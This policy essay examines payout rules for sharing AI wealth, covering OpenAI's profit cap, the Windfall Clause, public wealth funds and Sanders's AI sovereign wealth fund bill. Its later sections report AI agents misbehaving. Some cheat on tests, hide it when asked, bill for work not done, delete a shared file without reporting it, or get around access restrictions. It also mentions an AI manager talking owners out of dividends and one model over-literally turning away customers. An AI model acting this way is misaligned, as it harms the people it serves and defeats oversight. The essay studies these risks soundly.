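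As a payout rule, the cap had a rate of zero until an investor reached it and 100 percent after that. The nonprofit's board was responsible for enforcing it. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including on payouts. These limits were a sensible protection against self-dealing, but the board could still agree to new terms. If a charity makes a bad bargain, the power to sue generally belongs to state attorneys general rather than members of the public.

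OpenAI negotiated a separate cap on returns with each investor in advance and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the limit of 100 times did not necessarily apply to it.

The caps later seem to have become more generous to investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would become 249 times after five years and 619 times after ten. An investor who had not yet reached the cap, and whose stake grew by less than 20 percent a year, would never reach it. The nonprofit's right to everything above the cap might then have yielded nothing.

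### What the nonprofit got in exchange

In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan to replace what he called the "complex capped-profit structure" with ordinary shares. He argued in the letter, quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), but no longer did now that there were several strong competitors.

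OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a social mission alongside profit, on 28 October 2025 (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). It can pay investors unlimited returns. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the negotiations, involving two state attorneys general, took 18 months. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26 percent of the company. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion and gave the foundation a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

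Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The total that the caps would have allowed investors to receive is not public, but suppose it was $1 trillion. The table compares what the nonprofit would get from each arrangement, leaving out the possible extra shares.

| Total value that goes to OpenAI's owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
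| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

OpenAI can fairly say that the foundation received a very large stake in exchange for a claim that might never have paid anything. If the caps had risen by 20 percent a year for a decade, the company would have had to be worth $8.4 trillion before the old arrangement was better for the foundation. The critics object to the outcomes at the bottom of the table. The cap was written for a future in which AI produces so much of the world's income that a few investors could own a large part of it, and the nonprofit gave up most of what it could have claimed in that future.

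The board also bargained under pressure. According to Obsolete, investors in the last two funding rounds before Altman's letter had reportedly won the right to take back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not free itself from nonprofit control by certain deadlines. Easterbrook argued that managers who need new money have to treat their owners well. At OpenAI, the need for new money worked against the beneficiary because the cap limited the returns of the investors supplying it.

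The foundation gets cash from its 26 percent stake only if the company pays a dividend or the foundation sells shares, so the stake is not a payout rule either.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a promise that any AI company could make. In *The Windfall Clause*, they suggested that companies sign a binding commitment, long before they earn extreme profits, to give part of those profits away for the benefit of humanity. They measured the profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

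| Part of yearly profit, as a share of gross world product | Share to give away |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 percent | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

If gross world product is $120 trillion, the first bracket ends at $120 billion. A company that earns $100 billion owes nothing, and one that earns $500 billion owes $3.8 billion. A company that earns $2 trillion, far more than any company has earned, owes 1 percent of $1.08 trillion plus 20 percent of $800 billion, for a total of $170.8 billion, or 8.5 percent of its profit.

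The main argument for the clause is that signing it costs a company almost nothing. It would pay only if its owners were already richer than any in history, and it earns some goodwill in the meantime. The brackets also prevent a sudden jump in what the company owes, and the threshold rises with the world economy.

The weakness is that payouts are based on reported profit. An AI company that spends everything it earns on research and computing power can become very valuable while reporting no profit, and it would owe nothing for those years. A corporate group could also try to book its profits in an affiliate that had not signed the contract. The contract would therefore have to cover affiliates, define profit carefully and give somebody the right to sue.

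No AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's cap was the closest thing to one, and it lasted six years.

### The Public Wealth Fund and the 5 percent offer

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI next proposed a public wealth fund as part of a set of policy ideas, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings. It could buy a broad mix of long-term investments, both in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens," according to the passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

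OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". The proposal sets no payout rate and leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the money would come from. OpenAI has offered it for discussion and has not promised anybody a payment.

Altman's earlier suggestion was more definite. Large companies would owe a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, payable in shares. If a company paid in new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years and half after about 27.

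In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Egypt Independent, 2026) calculates that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from a March funding round. Altman wanted other leading US AI companies to give the same percentage to a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund. The talks had reportedly lasted more than a year and were still "conceptual" (The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*).

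The United States has about 342 million people, so $42.6 billion would give each person a single payment of about $125. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value a year, each person would get about $6 a year. A stake of that size in OpenAI alone could not provide a meaningful income for everyone, whatever the payout rule.

The choice of vehicle would matter as much as the percentage. An Alaska-style fund would let legislators set the size of the payment, and Alaska's legislators have cut theirs by more than half. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions the possibility of putting the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025. A later Congress would find it much harder to reduce a child's claim to shares in her own account, but most Americans are too old for such an account.

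President Trump said in June that the public could "essentially become a partner" in AI companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. His administration had already taken a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. But the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that as of July the White House had published no details about stakes in AI companies.

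Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had published a paper on economic policy that listed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI as one option to study in case AI disrupts the economy quickly. Anthropic did not specify a percentage or offer its own shares. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was not taking part in the equity talks.

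### How the Sanders bill would collect shares

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill on 18 June 2026, S. 4825, that would make large AI companies hand over half of their equity, ten times as much as OpenAI reportedly offered. In his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that these companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. On this view, the public has the same claim to AI wealth as Alaskans have to their oil.

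The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets out in unusual detail how its fund would get shares in companies. A company with 1,000 shares would have to issue 1,000 new ones to the Treasury, which would put them in the fund. The company would lose no cash, but an employee who owned 1 percent of it would then own half a percent. If the company later issued 50 shares to its staff, it would owe the fund another 50. It would have to hand over shares of every class in proportion, so a founder could not keep control through a special class with extra votes.

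The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies that also did other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business. A company that paid too few shares would face a penalty calculated as if the tax were 60 percent instead of 50.

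The threshold creates a cliff. A robotics start-up with sales of $199 million owes nothing, but at $201 million its owners lose half of their stake. Investors who expect a start-up to pass the threshold would presumably offer much less for its shares from the beginning. The Windfall Clause handles this better because it uses brackets.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members could not own shares in the companies, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

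The bill would require the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would not require the commission to earn a good return or pay the public. The fund's representatives on company boards could pursue the listed goals even at the expense of shareholders, including the fund itself. There may be good reasons for this, but it means the fund's manager would have no duty to produce the income people are supposed to live on.

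### What residents could claim

A summary that Sanders published, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It describes a yearly dividend of 5 percent to the Treasury, for direct payments "and other measures" to raise living standards, and estimates that the payments could exceed $1,000 a person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people.

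But the bill would not guarantee anyone $1,020. Congress could pay residents the whole $350 billion, pay them half of it ($510 each) and spend the rest on health care, or spend all of it on health care and pay them nothing. It could also spend the money on health care that taxes would otherwise have paid for, in which case taxpayers would gain.

The bill's wording is weaker than the summary suggests. It provides that 5 percent of the fund's average value, less running costs, is "authorized to be appropriated" each year, which only permits the spending. Congress has to pass a separate law to spend the money, and it often appropriates less than an earlier law authorized. Despite the talk of a dividend, the 5 percent works more like a limit on spending than a guaranteed minimum payout.

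Sanders cites Alaska's dividend as a model in the bill's findings, and Congress would be free to set the amount, as Alaska's legislators are. The bill strictly penalizes companies that withhold shares from the fund, but residents could not sue if Congress did not pay them.

The payout base also has problems. The bill averages month-end values from the same fiscal year, while Alaska's draw uses the average of five earlier years. Congress would therefore have to pass its budget before it knew the final amount, and a crash would reduce the payment almost at once. For shares with no market price, the Treasury secretary could choose any reasonable valuation method.

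### Paying 5 percent without dividends

The fund also needs cash to pay out, and most of its value would be in shares. If the companies pay no dividends, it has to sell 5 percent of its shares every year:

stake after n years = 50% × 0.95ⁿ

If the stake shrinks by 5% a year, it halves in about 13.5 years (0.95ⁿ = 0.5). The public would then own a quarter of each company instead of half.

Payments do not necessarily shrink as a result, because the remaining shares may have risen in price. The table shows the position after 14 yearly sales, assuming no new shares are issued and the population stays the same.

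| Yearly rise in share prices | Stake left | Value of the fund | Next year's 5 percent, per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.4 percent | $3.4 trillion | $500 |
| 5 percent | 24.4 percent | $6.8 trillion | $990 |
| 10 percent | 24.4 percent | $13.0 trillion | $1,900 |

These figures assume that the fund can sell at the market price. It would be selling about $350 billion of shares in a single industry in the first year, so it would probably have to accept less.

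Only very large dividends could replace the sales. A company pays the same dividend on every share, so for $350 billion to reach the fund, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5 percent of their market value. If they paid about 1.1 percent, the recent yield of the S&P 500, the fund would receive $77 billion, enough for $225 a person. To make up the difference, it would have to sell 3.9 percent of its shares each year, which would halve its stake in a little over 17 years. With half of the votes, the commission could block decisions, but it could not force a company to pay a larger dividend without support from other shareholders or directors.

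The bill deals with the problem in one sentence, which provides that no distribution "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, so the commission could choose to sell nothing. If the companies also paid no dividends, the fund would have no cash for residents, however much it was worth. The commission would have a reason to keep the shares, because its votes and board seats depend on them. The oil executives Jensen described had a similar reason to keep cash that their shareholders could have used.

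Paying the public by selling shares reduces public control, because each sale gives up some votes. Altman's yearly tax would avoid much of this loss. If each year the fund received new shares worth 2.5 percent of a company and sold 5 percent of its holding, its stake would settle at about a third of the company.

### The objections and the replies

The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and it forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Sanders's bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, which Congress would not have to divide this way. But the amount depends on the company's equity, not on how much AI business it does, so a court might treat it as a direct tax on property or as an uncompensated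 seizure. The voluntary transfer that OpenAI has discussed would avoid most of these objections, though it might still need an act of Congress.

Another objection is that the fund would hold only shares in AI companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that share prices were already high by historical standards in August 2026, and that canals, railways and the early internet all attracted too much investment before prices fell. If AI shares lost half their value, the possible payment would drop from $1,020 to $510 a person, perhaps while many people were losing their jobs.

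Sanders replies in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to bail companies out. But the fund would own half the shares, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. That would hurt families who had come to rely on the cheque and any public services Congress had paid for with the money. The fund could sell AI shares and buy a wider range of investments, as OpenAI's paper suggests and Norway does, but it would lose the votes that come with the shares it sold.

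The hardest objection, which Axios raises, is that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of the company's models. The question was current in July, when Tom's Hardware published *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A regulator who delayed a model for safety reasons would reduce the value of the public's shares. Voters might also resent the delay if their cheques depended on AI profits, much as Hammond hoped Alaskans would defend their fund.

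Sanders sees ownership as a way to slow AI down. His commission would have to consider public safety, and its members could not hold AI shares. These rules are a reasonable answer to conflicts of interest on the commission, but Congress would still spend the money and write the safety laws. The government already taxes corporate profits, so it has some interest in AI companies' success without owning any shares. Owning half of their equity would make that interest far larger. OpenAI's 5 percent would add less, but nobody has published any safeguards for it.

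In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the public to hold a stake in them as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If so, they might gain the government's protection in exchange for only a small stake. The shares could still be valuable to the public, but this possibility is a reason to settle the payout rule before accepting them.

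Critics also worry about competition. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that federal representatives with the same goals on every board would tend to vote the same way, so rival companies could act together. To prevent this kind of coordination, US antitrust law bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors through its votes, but the forum reasonably asks how anyone would enforce that when all the representatives have the same instructions.

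Policy analysts told The Center Square that companies would move abroad. Sanders anticipated this, and under the bill a company that moved would generally still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new one, or if its managers mainly ran it from the United States and it kept a significant business there. A company with substantial operations in its new home country would be exempt from this rule. The rule would also not stop researchers from leaving to start a new company in London or Singapore.

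### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The table gives the five parts of each rule, so far as anyone has specified them.

| Proposal | Base and rate | Recipient | Enforcer | Who can change it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's profit cap | All returns above each investor's cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | Nonprofit's board and state attorneys general | The board, with investors | Ended October 2025 |
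| Windfall Clause | Up to 50 percent of profit above 0.1 percent of gross world product | Causes that benefit humanity, as the contract specifies | Whoever the contract lets sue | Parties to the contract | No known signatory |
| Public Wealth Fund | Fund's returns, no rate | Citizens | None named | Nobody bound yet | Discussion paper |
| S. 4825 | Up to 5 percent of the fund's average value | Residents and public services, as Congress decides | Tax office for the shares, nobody for the payments | Congress | In committee |
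| OpenAI's 5 percent offer | 5 percent of shares once, no payout rate | The public, through an undecided vehicle | None named | OpenAI and the government | No published terms |
| Anthropic's policy paper | National funds' stakes in AI, no rate | The public | None named | Nobody bound yet | Idea for study |
| White House talks | Undecided | The public | None named | The administration and the companies | No published terms |

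S. 4825 went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January, but a new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

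## Whether a payout rule could bind a firm run by AI

The plans to share AI wealth would give the public shares in AI companies, but few specify how much those companies would have to pay out. The question gets harder if AI systems also run the companies. Such a firm might own data centres, warehouses and patents, while AI systems set its prices, choose its investments, sign its contracts and keep its accounts. Any human board would approve whatever the systems recommend. Humans would own all the shares but contribute no labour or judgement.

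A widow who distrusts her trustee can ask a lawyer to read the accounts, and unhappy REIT shareholders may find a rich investor to lead a challenge to management. The owners of an AI-run firm could replace one AI system with another, but they would probably need advice from a third to know whether they should. They also could not threaten to strike, because the firm does not use their work.

### How close real businesses are

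AI is still a long way from running real businesses profitably. In the largest documented trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading AI models each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). In 77 hours, they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742 in total, excluding computing costs.

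OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 a business, because it spent little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes delivered the same day. Its advertising cost more than the sales brought in, and it lost an average of $203 a business.

Trials with physical premises have lasted longer. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that after about four weeks the agent had spent more than $16,000 and brought in $5,700. It obtained permits and set up accounts with suppliers, while humans served customers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, apparently because it forgot what it had already bought.

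*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager of a San Francisco shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. A payout rule may have to last for decades, so a manager that forgets its own rules within months is poorly suited to following one.

The most worrying behaviour came from a trial in which the startup Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours they had no revenue, and one of them, Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. In an earlier trial by the same startup, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a model ran an existing phone app for 24 hours and also brought in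 no new revenue.

None of these businesses earned a profit, so their owners would have received nothing under a rule that required paying out all profits. But the trials were short, and most of the businesses started from scratch. The same models might do much better inside an established company with customers and capital, and Andon Labs thinks they are getting close to running a profitable business alone. An AI-run firm may be more likely to come from an ordinary company whose managers gradually hand decisions to AI than from a start-up with $1,000.

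### Would ownership alone protect people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that owning the capital may not be enough to protect people, though many assume it is. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms make what people want to buy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. If AI systems do the work, most people lose their main source of income, and firms and governments lose much of their reason to serve them.

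People could lose control of companies without any AI system trying to seize power. A company that checks every AI decision is slower than a rival that does not, so competition pushes owners to give up oversight. People might stay rich, through shares or government payments, while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

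Before the Industrial Revolution, Europe's landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics, so they were well placed to own the new economy. Yet much of the growth went to factories, mines and railways that other people built. People who live off wealth they do not manage could lose share in the same way, and even a small yearly loss adds up. A share of all wealth that shrinks by 1 percent a year halves in 69 years, and one that shrinks by 5 percent a year halves in about 14.

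But many of the landowners' descendants are still well off, and most live more comfortably than their ancestors did. Someone who only wants to live off her capital may not mind that others have grown rich faster.

Retirees are the optimists' best example. Millions of them live off savings, and the law protects their property although they could not defend it themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, makes the related argument that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition does not force anyone to let AI systems own property, because a person can tell her AI system to make as much money as possible for her and never check on it. If AI systems did earn a lot, governments could tax that income at more than 50 percent. The notes concede that only a small fraction of people would own much capital.

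A retiree may hold legal title to shares in a firm run by AI, but she can live off them only if the firm pays dividends or somebody will buy them. An AI system told to make its owner as rich as possible could reinvest every dollar for 40 years. Her shares might then be worth a great deal on paper, but they would have given her nothing to spend. To sell them, she would need a buyer who believed that the firm would eventually pay somebody.

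A payout rule would give owners income from their shares. It would also address part of Kulveit and colleagues' concern, because owners who receive most of a firm's profit can spend it on food and houses, giving other firms a reason to produce these things. It would not give owners the bargaining power that workers have, and it would depend on courts and governments that may need to please citizens less than they do now. People who own no shares would get nothing from it.

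It also matters whether the government or the firm makes the payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI profits to oil states, which depend less on their taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A government that distributes AI wealth gains power over the people who rely on the payments, as Alaskans have found with their dividend. Payments directly from the firm to its owners avoid this, although a government would still have to enforce them.

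### Do AI agents keep to rules when breaking them pays?

A payout rule requires the manager to give up money it could use for the task its owners set. The closest evidence comes from tests of reward hacking, where an AI agent cheats to get a good score. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

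Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one test, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

The choice of model therefore makes a large difference, and so do clear instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models and found that explicit rules against cheating cut its frequency from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent.

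Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what its model Claude did on real websites and systems. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and in others it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Mostly, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checked its safeguards. It thought more precise instructions might have prevented some of the failures, which is a reason for a payout rule to specify a number and a date instead of a duty to pay a fair dividend.

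A large firm would use thousands of agents, and they may learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If bookkeeping agents behave this way, accepting one improper entry could make such entries routine.

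These tests are only weak evidence about dividends. They mostly involve single tasks with a score to win, while a dividend is a legal duty that recurs for years, and none of them includes a payout rule. Keeping the money may help a manager whose owners ask it to maximise the firm's value in ten years, but not one asked to maximise the cash that reaches them.

Some models in Andon Labs' trial followed rules strictly, sometimes too strictly. Astra read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a form, which Gemini 4 Neon did twice. A manager as cautious as Astra might pay dividends more reliably than some of the people who control Brazilian companies. But a person who needs the money for 50 years cannot rely on one model's test scores, because the firm will presumably change models many times.

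### Profit as the manager calculates it

Suppose an AI-run firm has yearly revenue of 150 and true costs of 120. Its profit is 30, and a rule requiring it to pay out 90 percent of profit gives the owners 27. If the manager buys an extra 15 of computing power and records it as a running cost, the profit drops to 15 and the payout to 13.5.

The firm's purchase of computing power is a real transaction. An accountant at an ordinary company would ask whether it was a running cost or an investment, since an investment reduces profit only gradually. The question is much harder to answer for a firm run by AI, because computing power both keeps the firm running and makes it grow.

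Charges from affiliates raise the same problem. If the firm pays a sister company 15 for software, the payout falls by the same amount, much as an outside manager's fee reduces a REIT's taxable income. A tax inspector would normally compare the price with what other buyers pay, but software that one AI system wrote for another may have no other buyers.

A stricter rule could list the costs that count, set a limit on each and treat everything else as profit, including the extra 15. But it would hurt a firm whose legitimate costs rose above the limits, and somebody would have to keep updating the list for a business that changes every month.

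### Who can read the books

The owner can see from her bank statement that 13.5 arrived, but not that it should have been 27. An AI-run firm might make millions of small deals a day with other AI-run firms, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee. The tax office would need AI systems of its own to read the accounts.

Asking an AI manager whether it had followed the payout rule would not be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model that hides cheating in a test will not necessarily falsify a company's accounts, but these results are a good reason not to accept its own report as proof.

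An inspector can learn a lot without understanding every entry, because money that the firm earns and does not pay out has to go somewhere:

true profit = payout + increase in net assets − new money from investors

In the example, the firm pays out 13.5 and raises no new money. It ends the year with 16.5 more in assets, of which 15 is computing power and 1.5 is profit it openly retained. Its true profit was therefore 13.5 plus 16.5, or 30. A firm that reports little profit while its data centres double in size would attract attention in the same way.

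Inspection works well for cash, buildings and computer chips, but badly for software and AI models that the firm builds for itself, because their value is a matter of opinion. It also misses value that has moved to an affiliate unless the inspector counts the whole group. An AI-run firm might hold much of its wealth in these forms.

### Who could change the rule

A rich firm can try to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public opinion, and point out that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits. A payout rule leaves a firm less cash to spend on this, but only if the rule works.

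The firm could also move abroad to avoid the rule. It has no employees with houses and children at school, so it could transfer its legal home and software cheaply. Its data centres and warehouses would be harder to move, and its customers would stay where they are. A rule that applies to everything a firm sells in a country would therefore be harder to escape than one that applies to firms headquartered there.

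An AI manager may find that shareholders are the easiest people to persuade to give up a payout. Compulsory dividend laws often let them waive the payment. In Brazil, for example, a private company can withhold it if no shareholder at the meeting objects. Suppose the AI manager tells shareholders that they will be far richer in ten years if they give up their dividends. The forecast could be honest and even correct, but people who take no part in running the business have little basis for judging it. OpenAI's profit cap was also removed after investors offering money wanted it gone.

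### Why firms that keep their profits outgrow the rest

The forecast would be persuasive because retained earnings compound. If a firm raises no outside money, its growth depends on its return on capital and the payout rate:

growth rate = return × (1 − payout rate)

A firm that earns a 30 percent return grows by 30 percent a year if it retains all its profit, but by only 3 percent if it pays out 90 percent of it. The table shows what happens over ten years to firms that start with capital of 100.

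| Payout rate | Capital after ten years | Paid in first year | Paid in tenth year | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,379 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 percent | 761 | 7.5 | 46.6 | 220 |
| 50 percent | 405 | 15.0 | 52.8 | 305 |
| 90 percent | 134 | 27.0 | 35.2 | 310 |

The firm that retains everything grows about 13.8-fold, and the one that pays out 90 percent grows 1.34-fold. If firms exempt from the rule begin with only 1 percent of all capital, they hold just over half of it after 20 years. Even if every covered firm obeyed the rule, it would then cover less than half of the economy.

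This problem is much smaller at ordinary returns. At 7 percent, a firm that retains all its earnings roughly doubles in ten years, while one that pays out 90 percent of them grows by 7 percent in total. REITs and family trusts can sustain high payouts partly because they give up so little growth.

In the table, 90 percent also looks like the wrong rate for a very profitable firm. Over ten years, a 50 percent payout gives the owners almost as much money and leaves the firm with three times as much capital. But an 80-year-old might reasonably prefer 90 percent, since she gets 27 in the first year instead of 15.

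Returns of 30 percent probably would not last for 20 years. As the exempt firms grew, they would run out of good projects and compete with each other for customers, energy and chips. Owners could also protect their wealth by using their dividends to buy shares in the exempt firms, but those firms would owe them no payments.

### Raising the money back

Firms that pay dividends can also sell new shares. The firm in the example could earn 30, pay out 27 and raise 27 from investors. It would then grow by 30 percent, as fast as a firm that retained everything. REITs work this way, and raising money from investors also subjects them to the outside scrutiny that Easterbrook wanted.

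One difficulty is that the beneficiaries are supposed to live off the payouts, and money they spend on rent and food is not available to invest. If the firm can raise only what the recipients do not spend, the growth formula becomes:

growth rate = return × (1 − payout rate × share of payouts spent)

A firm that pays out 90 percent of its profits grows by 19.2 percent a year, or about 5.8-fold in ten years, if recipients spend 40 percent of their payouts and reinvest the rest in the firm. Over the same period it grows 13.8-fold if they spend nothing, and only 1.34-fold, or 3 percent a year, if they spend everything.

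Other investors could make up the shortfall. But after ten years of compounding, the exempt firms would own much of the spare money, so they would be buying up the firms that pay dividends.

New investors also have to trust accounts that only AI systems can read. If they expect the manager to waste a quarter of whatever they put in, they will want shares worth 36 in return for 27. If they are too pessimistic, the existing owners lose 9 on the sale, a third of the dividend they just received. In a financial panic, new investors might not buy shares at all, as REITs found in 2008.

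Outside capital therefore works best when recipients save much of their income, investors can check the accounts and markets are calm. It would be simpler to exempt no firm. If every firm that sells in a country must pay, none can outgrow the others by avoiding the rule there. They could still grow more slowly than firms abroad, and governments that worry about this would be tempted to lower the rate.

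### Sturdier designs and their costs

A rule could require the firm to pay out a share of revenue instead of profit. In the example, 18 percent of revenue is 27, the same as 90 percent of true profit, and the owners receive that amount however much computing power the manager buys. Revenue is easier to check because customers have records of what they paid.

But the firm owes 27 even in a year when it earns nothing, and has to take the money from its capital. A grocery chain that keeps 2 percent of its sales as profit could not pay 18 percent of revenue in any year. A single rate for all industries would have to be very low, while separate rates would give firms a new reason to lobby. Goods that pass through several companies would also incur the charge several times, which would encourage those companies to merge.

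A firm could instead issue new shares to the public every year, as Altman suggested, which would use none of its cash and so would not slow its growth. If it issued new shares equal to 2 percent of its existing shares each year, the public would own 18 percent of the firm after ten years. In the example with a 30 percent return, where the firm starts out worth 100, that stake would be worth about 248. The number of new shares would not depend on profit, so the firm could not reduce it by padding its costs.

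This helps people who do not already own the firm. Existing owners would gain nothing from receiving new shares, as with REIT dividends paid in shares. The public would also need dividends or buyers for its shares. The rule could require dividends once the firm's growth slowed, but the manager would report the figures used to decide when payments begin.

A government could offer favourable tax treatment only to firms that make the required payouts. This has worked for REITs, but it would be a weak incentive for a firm that earns 30 percent a year. Such a firm could give up the tax break, pay 21 percent corporate tax, retain the rest and still grow about 8.4-fold in ten years.

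A far stronger rule would make payment a condition of operating, so that a government could bar a firm that did not pay from selling its products or connecting to the power grid. But if the firm ran hospitals or much of the food supply, shutting it down would hurt the people the rule was meant to protect, and the manager could expect the government to hold back. A fine of several times the missing amount would be easier to impose than a shutdown.

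Automatic transfer would take the payout decision away from the manager. Banks could hold back a share of every payment to the firm and send it to the beneficiaries, much as employers withhold tax from wages. This would protect the beneficiaries only if the people who could stop the transfer had no use for the money themselves. Alaska's dividend law seemed to make payment automatic, until a governor halved the dividend in 2016 with a budget veto.

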